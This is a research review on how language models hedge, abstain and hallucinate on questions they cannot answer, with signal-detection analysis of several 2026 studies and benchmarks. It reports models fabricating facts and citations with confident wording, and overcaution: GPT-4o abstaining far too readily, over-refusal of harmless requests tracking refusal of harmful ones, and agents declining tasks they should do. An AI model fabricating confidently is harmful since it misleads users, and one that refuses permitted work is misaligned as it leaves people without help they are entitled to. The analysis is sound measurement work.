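### Hedges that nobody asked for

People seldom ask a chatbot to rate its confidence, so they rely on its wording. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested whether that wording indicates errors. They gave five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, 142 factual questions, each in a complete form and in a form that left out what the question was about. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Two of the researchers rated 5,620 responses, of which 1,420 were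 replies to the factual questions. The rest came from opinion questions and from tests of how models treat different users.

When the questions were incomplete, the models asked for clarification or declined 34% of the time and answered the rest. Of the answers they gave, 52% were wrong, up from 39%. The models said whom or what they had assumed the question was about, or pointed out that something was missing, in only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions.

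The models gave 75.3% of their wrong answers without a hedge such as "I think" or "might". That total includes only 2.1% with emphatic words such as "definitely", and 73.2% in a middle category of plain statements and mild qualifiers such as "likely". The share without a hedge ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super.

The models hedged more often when they were wrong, on 25% of wrong answers compared with 11% of right ones. The AUROC was only 0.56, partly because hedges were rare. Most right and wrong answers got the same code for their wording, and the AUROC counts each such tie as half a success. The d′ formula from signal detection theory allows for this by assuming that a model hedges when its doubt passes some cut-off. It gives a d′ of about 0.54, which would correspond to an AUROC of 0.65 if the models had expressed their doubt in finer steps. So the models chose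 when to hedge somewhat better than the published figure suggests, but still poorly. Of the hedged answers, 64% were wrong, compared with 40% of the unhedged ones.

The two raters agreed closely on which replies were correct, but both had marked requests for clarification as errors, against their own rules. After checking the labels, Sadi and colleagues changed 247 of them to abstentions, 238 of which were replies to incomplete questions. The final count for those questions is 239 abstentions, and the remaining one was a reply that ran out of space. Before the check, the models appeared almost never to abstain, although they had abstained on a third of the incomplete questions. The raters also agreed only moderately at first on what counted as a hedge, but agreed perfectly after rereading the definitions and scoring that column again. The exact percentages therefore depend on how they settled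 the borderline cases.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

A confidence score could predict errors without affecting what the model does. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain. The researchers, mostly at Google DeepMind, ran the experiments in four phases.

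In the first phase, models answered 1,000 SimpleQA questions that the researchers had converted to multiple choice, with four options and no way to abstain. The confidence score was the probability the model assigned to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often the model was right. GPT-4o got 64% right, and its confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90.

In the second phase, the researchers added a fifth option for abstaining and warned the models that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions, and its confidence from the first phase predicted which ones. A 10-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was 77%. Confidence was about ten times as strong a predictor as the question's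 difficulty, its topic, or how easily a search could find relevant text.

But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, and GPT-4o used its confidence poorly when deciding whether to abstain. In the first phase, it got 637 questions right and 363 wrong. In the second, when it could abstain, it got 300 right and 134 wrong. If it would have chosen the same options both times, it answered 47% of the questions it knew and 37% of those it didn't, which gives a d′ of about 0.3. By comparison, an AUROC of 0.90 corresponds to a d′ of about 1.8. If GPT-4o had abstained equally often but always on its least confident answers, about 94% of its remaining answers should have been right. Only 69% were, not much better than the 64% it got by answering everything. These estimates are rough because GPT-4o's preferred option changed on 18% of the questions. Even so, the abstentions alone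 would suggest that GPT-4o could hardly tell known from unknown questions, although its probabilities separated them well.

The third phase tested cause and effect by changing the model's internal activity. This requires an open model, so the researchers used Google's Gemma 3 27B. They took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its best answer to abstaining and 25 on which this preference was slight, and calculated the difference in average internal activity between the two groups. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model responded to 500 other questions. Gemma normally abstained on 28% of them. The largest change towards low confidence raised this to 67%, and the largest change towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

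Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a choice. The 67% figure is nearly circular, because they define the shift in confidence as the change in the probability of the best real answer minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so this difference, together with the starting values, determines whether it abstains. The direction they added has a related problem, because they found it by contrasting strong and weak preferences for answering over abstaining. The experiment shows that this internal preference controls the choice, but it is weaker evidence that a separate sense of confidence does.

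It also doesn't show that Gemma abstains on what it doesn't know. Gemma's confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.62. As the push moved from low to high confidence, the share of questions Gemma answered rose from 34% to 93%, but its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59% to 54%. Accuracy would have fallen much further if the extra questions had mostly been ones it didn't know.

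In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a stated threshold, and varied the threshold from 0% to 100%. This is close to the test that Kalai and colleagues propose for behavioural calibration, though without a stated penalty for errors. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it was far too cautious. The fitted rule for the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain is roughly

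threshold = 1.8 × confidence − 98

When GPT-4o is 80% confident, it should answer at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. By this rule, its behaviour would match the instruction only at 122% confidence, so it was too cautious at every possible confidence level. The multiplier was 1.5 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma.

The instruction at first had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on less than 5% of questions at thresholds below 80%. The researchers tried 20 rewordings and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A leaderboard that gave all models the original instruction would have shown Gemma as unable to adjust how often it abstains, although rewording the instruction was enough to make it do so.

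Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In all four models, these ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did. But they helped to predict abstention even after the analysis accounted for the probabilities. A model's stated confidence therefore gives information about how it will act that its probabilities don't, even if it adds little about whether the model is right.

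### Reading the model's internal activity

Kumaran and colleagues also used a linear probe to look for confidence in Gemma's internal activity, which consists of thousands of numbers at each stage of processing a question. A probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers choose the weights so that the total predicts something they have already labelled, such as whether the model's answer was right, and then test the probe on new examples. Just before Gemma answered, a probe accounted for 58% of the variation in its probability-based confidence and 39% of the variation in its ratings. But the same activity predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, so in this setting it contained little information about correctness that Gemma could have acted on.

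A model may not use a signal that a probe can read. Researchers set the probe's weights when they train it, and later stages of the model may not combine its internal values in the same way. For example, the classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained for *Inside-Out* could pick out right answers that the model never gave in 1,000 attempts. To find out whether a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

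In 2024, Javier Ferrando and other researchers broke the activity of Google's Gemma 2 models down into simpler patterns, known as features. Some features became active for people, films, cities and songs the model knew facts about, and others for ones it didn't. Strengthening the features for unknown names made the model decline to answer questions about familiar ones, while strengthening those for known names led it to make up facts about unfamiliar ones. The researchers found these features in the base model, before any training to act as an assistant, so later training seems to have used a distinction that was already there.

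In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their account, the model declines to answer by default. A group of features that represents being unable to answer is active whenever someone asks the model a question, and features for familiar names suppress it. The model therefore answers a question about Michael Jordan's sport but declines to answer one about Michael Batkin, an invented person. When the researchers activated the features for a known answer, the model made up a sport for Batkin.

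The account also suggests how some fabrications arise. When the Anthropic researchers asked for a paper by the well-known computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, the model named one he hadn't written. His name was apparently familiar enough to suppress the default, even though the model couldn't recall any of his papers. This would explain why Fan and colleagues found that models were more likely to fabricate about obscure real works than about invented ones. The Anthropic researchers traced only a few examples in one model, so their work doesn't show how many fabrications arise this way.

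These mechanisms respond to names, but a question can be unanswerable even if it contains no unfamiliar name. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied mathematics and programming prompts with no valid answer. For instance, the cotangent of −540° is undefined, but a model may reply that it is 0. Du and Hu tested 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They looked for a single direction in the internal activity before the reply began that separated impossible prompts from similar possible ones. The average AUROC was 0.94, and the lowest for any combination of model and subject was 0.84. Yet the models often answered the impossible prompts anyway, and they never gave a plain refusal in the cases that Du and Hu checked.

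Du and Hu conclude that the models recognize impossibility but that this information doesn't reach whatever makes them refuse. Their main evidence is that the impossibility direction is almost at right angles to the direction that controls refusals of harmful requests, with an average cosine of 0.09, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. This is weaker support than it seems, because there is little reason to expect the two directions to match. A developer wouldn't want a model to respond to an undefined cotangent as it would to a request for a weapon. A more informative comparison, with replies that acknowledged the problem in some way, gave an average cosine of 0.40, which suggests that recognition and behaviour are partly connected.

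The direction might also track surface features that go with impossibility, such as a zero in the denominator, since the impossible prompts came from only 16 kinds of mathematical problem and eight kinds of programming error. An experiment by Du and Hu gives some evidence against this. When they shifted Mistral-7B's internal activity along the direction while it worked on valid programming prompts, the model wrongly treated up to 35% of them as invalid. Shifts in random directions had almost no effect. The signal can therefore influence what the model does, but it is often too weak to do so without being strengthened.

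All of this concerns prompts that break a formal rule. Du and Hu don't claim that it applies to missing facts, and it may not. A model can work out from the prompt that a division by zero is invalid, but if asked about an obscure birthday, it can't tell from the question alone whether it has stored the date.

### Which signals an index can use

Unlike abstentions, a confidence score for every answer would let a tester apply any cut-off afterwards and count the known and unknown questions above it. That would help with models such as o4-mini, which abstain too rarely to give a reliable d′. The scores would also show whether a model that fabricates a lot lacks a usable confidence signal or has one but does not use it, as was largely the case for GPT-4o in the second phase of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

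Testers can collect ratings from any model, open or closed. The AUROC depends only on the order of a model's ratings, so it isn't affected if one model uses higher numbers than another. But if a model gives nearly every answer the same rating, there is little order to measure. Cacioli cites a study in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Calculating the AUROC also requires both right and wrong answers, so a tester still has to make the model answer the questions it declined.

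Probabilities are more informative in these studies but harder to get. Mason and Anand obtained them for five more models, including the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3, through a commercial service that returns only the five most likely candidates for each piece of text. Entropy still separated answerable from unanswerable questions, with AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.88. But Mason and Anand note that the companies behind the leading models now typically return only text. Sadi and colleagues couldn't get probabilities even for open models, because the service they used left the probability fields empty.

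An index based on entropy could also penalize a model for admitting ignorance. Mason and Anand warn that when a model trained to admit ignorance writes "I don't know", its entropy may be as low as that of a confident right answer. Made-up citations are another problem, because the models wrote them with lower entropy than real ones.

Outsiders can't use probes or features to rank closed models, because they have no access to the models' internal activity. A company could run a probe on its own model and publish the result, but nobody else could check it. Even with open models, researchers have to fit a separate probe to each one and choose which stage of processing to read, so a higher score might only mean that they found a better probe.

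Such a ranking would also measure something other than how the models behave. Two models that give the same replies are equally useful to their users, even if a probe finds a clear sign of ignorance in one and nothing in the other. The difference matters to the developer, who could train the first model to act on the signal it already has but would need another way to make the second abstain.

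## How the indices compare with capability benchmarks and with each other

An index of how models act on questions they can't answer is useful only if it measures something that tests of general ability don't. It should also broadly agree with other indices of the same trait. Psychologists call the first property discriminant validity and the second convergent validity, following a 1959 paper by Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske. Discriminant validity isn't enough by itself, because random scores would also be unrelated to ability.

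The practice of checking safety benchmarks against general ability goes back to *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and others, some of whom later built MASK. Its main finding, as Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, is that models' rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a score for their general capability. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in ability as a gain in safety.

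### AA-Omniscience and the Intelligence Index

When Jackson and colleagues released AA-Omniscience, they plotted each model's net score against its score on their company's Intelligence Index, which then combined ten other tests of science, mathematics, programming, following instructions and using tools. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Intelligence Index but had poor net scores. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, did poorly on the index but had a good net score, better than those of Kimi K2 Thinking and Grok 4 Fast, which have broader capabilities.

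Jackson and colleagues conclude that general intelligence doesn't reliably predict knowledge or a low hallucination rate. The few exceptions support the word "reliably", but the overall correlation could still be fairly strong. The three models with net scores above zero were also among the most capable at the time.

The net score is also an awkward measure for this comparison, because at launch a model could rank high through caution alone. Jackson and colleagues put Llama 3.1 405B among the models with lower accuracy and low hallucination rates, so it owed its high rank largely to caution. gpt-oss-120b and Claude 4.5 Haiku make a better comparison because their accuracy was similar. Haiku had a much lower hallucination rate, so its better net score came from giving fewer wrong answers.

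The launch comparison cannot be repeated with the current Intelligence Index. Accuracy and the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience now make up 15% of that index, so correlating the two indices would partly correlate AA-Omniscience with itself.

The hallucination rate's weight of 5% sounds too small to matter, but its effect depends on how much the models differ on everything else. Suppose hallucination rates have a standard deviation of 25 points across models. They then contribute a standard deviation of 1.25 points to the Intelligence Index. If the rest of the index is unrelated to hallucination and contributes 10 points, the correlation between the index and a low hallucination rate is

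1.25 / √(1.25² + 10²) = 0.12

Leading models score closer together. If the rest of the index adds only 2 points of spread among them, the correlation rises to 0.53, even though hallucination is still unrelated to the other tests. Removing the two AA-Omniscience components from the index before comparing avoids this. The remaining index would still depend partly on factual knowledge if it includes tests like those in the launch version, several of which cover science and other academic subjects.

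### Two Gemini models with the same accuracy

Comparing successive models from one developer comes closer to holding ability constant. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reportedly had almost the same accuracy on AA-Omniscience, about 55%, but their hallucination rates differed by 38 points. The newer model's rate was 50%, so the older model's was 88%. At that accuracy, wrong answers fell from about 40 per hundred questions to about 22.

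The two models are nearly equal in accuracy, so the hallucination rate clearly adds information here. They may have missed somewhat different questions, but that probably explains little of a 38-point gap between two such similar models.

Google's newer model must have abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong. If it had withheld answers at random, cutting the wrong answers from 40 to 22 would have removed the same proportion of right answers, and accuracy would have fallen to about 31%.

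The newer model wasn't necessarily better than its predecessor at telling known questions from unknown ones. If both models had a d′ of 1.5, a higher criterion alone could lower the share of unknown questions answered from 88% to 50%, while lowering the share of known questions answered only from almost 100% to 93%. Accuracy would drop by three or four points, which a small gain in knowledge could offset. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can change a model's conduct a great deal with little change in its accuracy, but it doesn't show whether sensitivity or the criterion changed.

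### When models hardly ever abstain

The non-hallucination rate in *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) reveals little about abstention because the models tested rarely abstained. The rate is the share of replies that were either correct or abstentions, which is 100% minus the overall error rate. The benchmark put 1,281 factual questions, generated from Wikipedia pages, to 24 models. On average, the models abstained on 2.28% of the questions. Qwen3.5-4B abstained most often, on 10.07%.

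To check whether abstentions affected the ranking, Deniz and colleagues compared it with a ranking by precision of answers. Kendall's tau between the two was 0.934. Tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so these rankings disagreed on about one pair in thirty.

This follows from how the measures are defined. The non-hallucination rate exceeds precision by

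share of questions declined × (1 − precision)

When a model declines almost no questions, its non-hallucination rate, precision and accuracy are all close to the same number. For example, if a model declines 2.28% of questions and has a precision of 86%, its non-hallucination rate is about 0.3 points higher than its precision.

Two measures can be close in value and still rank models differently, because most of these models scored within a few points of each other. The table shows four of these models, with accuracy and hallucination rate calculated from the published figures.

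| | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 | Claude 4.5 | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-hallucination rate | 92.9% | 92.7% | 91.8% | 85.0% |
| Abstentions | 2.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 10.1% |
| Precision of answers | 92.7% | 92.7% | 91.3% | 83.3% |
| Accuracy | 90.2% | 92.7% | 85.5% | 74.9% |
| Hallucination rate | 72% | 99% | 56% | 60% |

Claude 4.5 ranks third of the 24 models on non-hallucination rate but about fifteenth on accuracy on all questions. For the 24 models, these two rankings have a Kendall's tau of about 0.62. So the agreement of 0.934 holds only when accuracy is measured on the questions a model chose to answer.

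Gemini 3 is a more extreme case. On the same replies, it ranks second on the non-hallucination rate and last on the hallucination rate, because it knew most of the answers and abstained on about one question in the whole test. The choice of index can therefore reverse which of two models appears to hallucinate less, even when the questions, prompt and grader are the same.

Deniz and colleagues also compared their ranking with those from three older tests. Kendall's tau was 0.70 with SimpleQA, 0.65 with TriviaQA and 0.29 with TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. When they generated their own test three times from scratch, the tau between versions was about 0.74, so 0.70 with SimpleQA is nearly as high as one could expect. But since the models almost never abstained, these results mainly show that the tests rank models similarly by how much they know.

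### What 56 benchmarks have in common

Desai and colleagues studied agreement between benchmarks on a larger scale, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of ability and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what their designers claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and checked whether benchmarks in the same group ranked models more similarly than benchmarks in different groups. They left out eight benchmarks, four because leading models hardly differed on them and four because the scores depended on whether models followed the answer format.

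None of the groups covers factual abstention or hallucination. Desai and colleagues placed TruthfulQA under knowledge and counted a declined question as wrong if it had a right answer, which can understate what a model knows. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 666 of 1,000 questions on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security, and got no credit for any of those it could have answered.

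Several of their results are still relevant to hallucination indices. Model rankings on knowledge benchmarks correlated with rankings on reasoning benchmarks about as strongly as rankings within either group correlated with each other. For each pair of benchmarks, they also tested whether one ability value per model predicted its replies as well as a separate value for each benchmark did. Using two values raised the AUROC by an average of 0.011 for a knowledge test paired with a reasoning test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. The choice of ability test to compare with a hallucination index may therefore matter little, provided the test doesn't include the index.

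Benchmarks within the same safety group often agreed poorly. Some correlations among bias tests, and among tests of whether models decline harmful requests, were near or below zero. Desai and colleagues caution that "bias" may cover several unrelated things, so low correlations don't necessarily mean the tests are badly made. "Hallucination" may also cover several unrelated things, as the two rankings of Gemini 3 illustrate.

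Desai and colleagues also found that how benchmarks are scored predicted their agreement with each other better than what they are supposed to measure. Most hallucination indices use a language model as grader, so their agreement could come partly from this shared method. However, in the study's comparison of scoring methods, the benchmarks graded by a language model all tested whether models decline harmful requests, which makes the effect of the grader hard to separate from the effect of the subject.

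Their clearest result is that models that declined more harmful requests also tended to decline more harmless ones. Deniz and colleagues found the same with newly generated prompts (rank correlation 0.84). Desai and colleagues report that giving each model separate values for these two groups raised AUROC by 0.062, more than for any other pair. But they note that their single-value model can't represent an inverse relationship. They reversed the scores of two other groups to get round this, but don't describe doing so here. A single trait, a general readiness to decline, might therefore explain the results of both kinds of test.

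Models that decline harmful requests more often may also abstain more often on factual questions. In the results from Deniz and colleagues, the share of harmful requests a model declined or handled safely has a rank correlation of about 0.67 with the share of factual questions on which it abstained. The paper also contains a second set of safety rates, which differs widely from the first for some models (Gemma-3-27B has 85.5% in one and 13.5% in the other). With the second set, the correlation is about 0.56.

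This is weak evidence, because five of the more cautious models belong to the Qwen3.5 family and several others abstained on only two or three questions. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is also an exception, since it handled 99.4% of harmful requests safely but abstained on 0.2% of factual questions.

Combining measures into one score can hide such patterns. Deniz and colleagues examined an existing safety score that averages nine tests. Seven test whether models decline harmful requests, and two check whether their replies contain harmful language. The average of the seven had a Kendall's tau of 0.67 with the new safety test, but the average of all nine had a tau of about zero. Models that frequently declined requests tended to do well on the seven refusal tests and badly on the two language tests. The same could happen in a score that adds accuracy to one minus the hallucination rate, if the most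 accurate models also guess most often.

Published leaderboards allow only a crude check of whether the indices agree on factual abstention. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 89% on SimpleQA Verified and, at its high setting, 81% on AA-Omniscience. Claude Opus 4 had a rate of 20% on SimpleQA Verified, and its successor, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 48% on AA-Omniscience. The Claude model had a much lower rate on both tests, but the gap was 69 points on SimpleQA Verified and 33 on AA-Omniscience. The change of Claude model may explain some of that difference, and the tests' questions and instructions may explain some as well.

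### Separating sensitivity from criterion across tests

If indices disagree because models set their criterion differently on different tests, the indices' estimates of sensitivity should agree better than their raw scores do. Two relevant studies from 2026 cover whether a model should act, for example by using a tool, as well as whether it should answer, so their results apply to factual questions only by analogy.

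*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case where accuracy doesn't show how two models differ. On When2Call, a test of deciding whether to call a tool, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have.

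To measure the two quantities separately, Dong and colleagues wrote 1,880 questions about physical situations. A question describes an object, its state and a tool, and asks whether using the tool is wise. Each state has a number, with 0 as normal. A very dry room is at −2 and a dangerously wet one at +3. A humidifier adds 2. The evidence for using a tool is the distance by which it brings the state closer to normal:

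evidence = |state before| − |state after|

In the very dry room, the humidifier gives 2 − 0 = 2, so the right answer is yes. In the dangerously wet room, it gives 3 − 5 = −2, so the right answer is no. The model needs the same knowledge about humidifiers both times, and only the state of the room changes the answer.

They then fitted a curve to how often each model says yes:

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(evidence − τ)))

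The slope a is the sensitivity, and the criterion τ is the amount of evidence at which the model says yes half the time. A τ above zero means the model is too reluctant to act. The models responded to whether the evidence was positive or negative, but hardly at all to its size. The slope therefore mostly measures how well they separate helpful actions from harmful ones.

Dong and colleagues estimated sensitivity for 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, from 0.34 for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters to 0.58 for Qwen3 with 32 billion. They also compared their results with four other tests of when to act, using the 18 models for which all the estimates were reliable enough. Sensitivity correlated significantly with d′ on three of the four tests, even after they accounted for model size.

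The criterion did not carry over in the same way. Its correlation with the criterion on the other tests was close to zero for three tests and 0.51 for the fourth, but the 0.51 depended on three models. A model that was reluctant to act on one test was therefore not reliably reluctant on another.

The comparison may understate how stable the criterion is. Dong and colleagues left out models whose criterion lay beyond the range of their evidence scale, but these most extreme models could have shown a relationship most clearly. They also compared τ with the usual criterion from signal detection theory, although τ closely tracks that criterion divided by sensitivity (d′), so differences in sensitivity could have obscured the relationship.

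Their next experiment tested whether changing the criterion on one test changes it on others. In each of four models, they found a direction in the internal activity that made the model more ready to say yes. They then trained a copy of each model to imitate the altered version, which built the change into the copy's parameters. On six outside tests, the copies became more ready to act in all 23 scored cases. Where they could calculate an AUROC from the models' probabilities, it stayed within 0.02 of its original value.

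Whether accuracy rose or fell depended on how often the model used tools before the change. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points for models that had used tools too rarely. On one test, Mistral-Small-24B already used tools whenever it should, so the change only added mistakes, and its accuracy fell by about ten points.

Part of this change was a preference for the word "yes". When Dong and colleagues reworded their own questions so that "no" meant acting, most of the shift reversed direction. But on the two outside tests that don't use yes/no answers, two models trained this way moved further than copies trained only to favour "yes", so some of the change must have been in readiness to act.

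Size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so one was far too reluctant to act and the other too ready. This difference, like the one between the two Gemini models, suggests that a developer's training choices can change a model's caution between releases.

### Agents that should stop

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models as agents that use software tools, on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent should go ahead. The other task is the same except for one change, such as a missing detail, a failing tool or two conflicting records, that means the agent should decline or ask for clarification. The main score is the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always abstains scores 0%, and one that decides at random can't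 average more than 25%.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. The table shows that they reached these scores in different ways. The d′ and criterion are calculated from the first two rows. Here the criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves, so zero is neutral and a negative value means the model leans towards acting. For the two GPT models, the first row is estimated from other published figures, and the second covers only pairs in which the model completed the task it should have done.

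| | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acted when it should | 76.5% | 90.5% | 91.7% | about 77% | about 88% |
| Abstained when it should | 79.0% | 65.4% | 43.6% | 64.0% | 59.8% |
| Both tasks right | 59.4% | 59.5% | 39.7% | 48.7% | 52.5% |
| d′ | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.2 | about 1.1 | about 1.4 |
| Criterion | 0.0 | −0.5 | −0.8 | about −0.2 | about −0.5 |

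Opus 4.7 was the only one of the 17 models that abstained correctly more often than it acted correctly. Both Google models leaned clearly towards acting. GPT-5.5 was much readier to act than GPT-5.4, and its d′ also appears to be higher. With 263 pairs, the difference in criterion is well beyond what chance would produce, but the difference in d′ is borderline. GPT-5.5's hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience was slightly lower than GPT-5.4's, so its greater readiness to act as an agent didn't come with a greater readiness to guess at facts.

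These d′ values measure judgement less cleanly than those for factual questions. An agent that tries a task but fails to complete it counts as not having acted, so a more competent agent gets a higher d′ even if its judgement is no better. An agent that stops without explaining why counts as not having abstained. Liu and colleagues grouped these silent stops with other replies, and together they made up 17.8% of the runs in which the agent should have abstained, but giving partial credit for them hardly changed the ranking.

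Liu and colleagues conclude that the ability to abstain is largely independent of the ability to do tasks, because models that completed one task of a pair were, if anything, slightly less likely to abstain correctly on the other (average correlation −0.10). But models using the same criterion on both tasks would also produce this result. A model that leans towards acting is right more often on the first task and less often on the second, which can cancel out any benefit a more capable model gets from better judgement on both. Testing whether judgement is independent of ability requires correlating d′ with ability, rather than accuracy on one task with accuracy on the other.

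They also report that newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by abstaining better, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at abstaining. For Claude and Gemini, the comparison mixes age with size. The only Gemini models tested were Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the three Claude models were a Haiku, a Sonnet and an Opus, which Anthropic sells as its small, medium and large models. The GPT models are a better test of change over time, and they show no steady trend. On pairs where the model completed the first task, correct abstention was 66.5% for GPT-5, 53.2% for GPT-5.1, 59.2% for GPT-5.2, 64.0% for GPT-5.4 and 59.8% for GPT-5.5.

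### A trait of the model or a product of the test

These results may mean that how a model acts on questions it does not know is a separate trait, set mostly by how developers train it. The Gemini and Mistral comparisons support this, because models of similar accuracy or equal size differed greatly in caution. The training experiment by Dong and colleagues is stronger evidence, since they changed only the criterion and saw the effect on every outside test.

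Alternatively, an index may mix knowledge with caution in proportions that depend on the test. The hallucination rate fits this description, because it covers a different set of questions once a model learns more answers. The same replies can also rank a model second on one hallucination measure and last on another. Even after Dong and colleagues separated out the criterion, they could predict little about its value on most tests from its value on another.

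Both readings can be true if a model's measured criterion combines a general level of caution with a test-specific part, which depends on the wording, the kinds of questions and how the model interprets the instructions. Training that changes the general level would shift the criterion on every test, as Dong and colleagues found. But if the test-specific part varies more between models than the general level does, a model's criterion on one test would still be a poor predictor of its criterion on another.

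On this account, an index is more dependable for comparing two versions of a model than for comparing models from different developers. Two versions are likely to interpret a test's instructions in similar ways, so more of the difference between their scores should reflect a real change in caution. Much of an equally large difference between models from different developers could disappear on another test.

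It is less clear whether sensitivity is an ability that improves with general capability. It rose with model size in the tests of acting, but on factual questions the Refusal Index was only weakly linked to accuracy, and in Roig's tests with documents, size was a poor predictor of how often a model fabricated. This may be because deciding whether something is worth doing draws on the same reasoning as other tasks, while knowing whether one has stored a fact does not. The mixed results could also come from how the tests measure performance, since abstaining lowers accuracy on factual tests.
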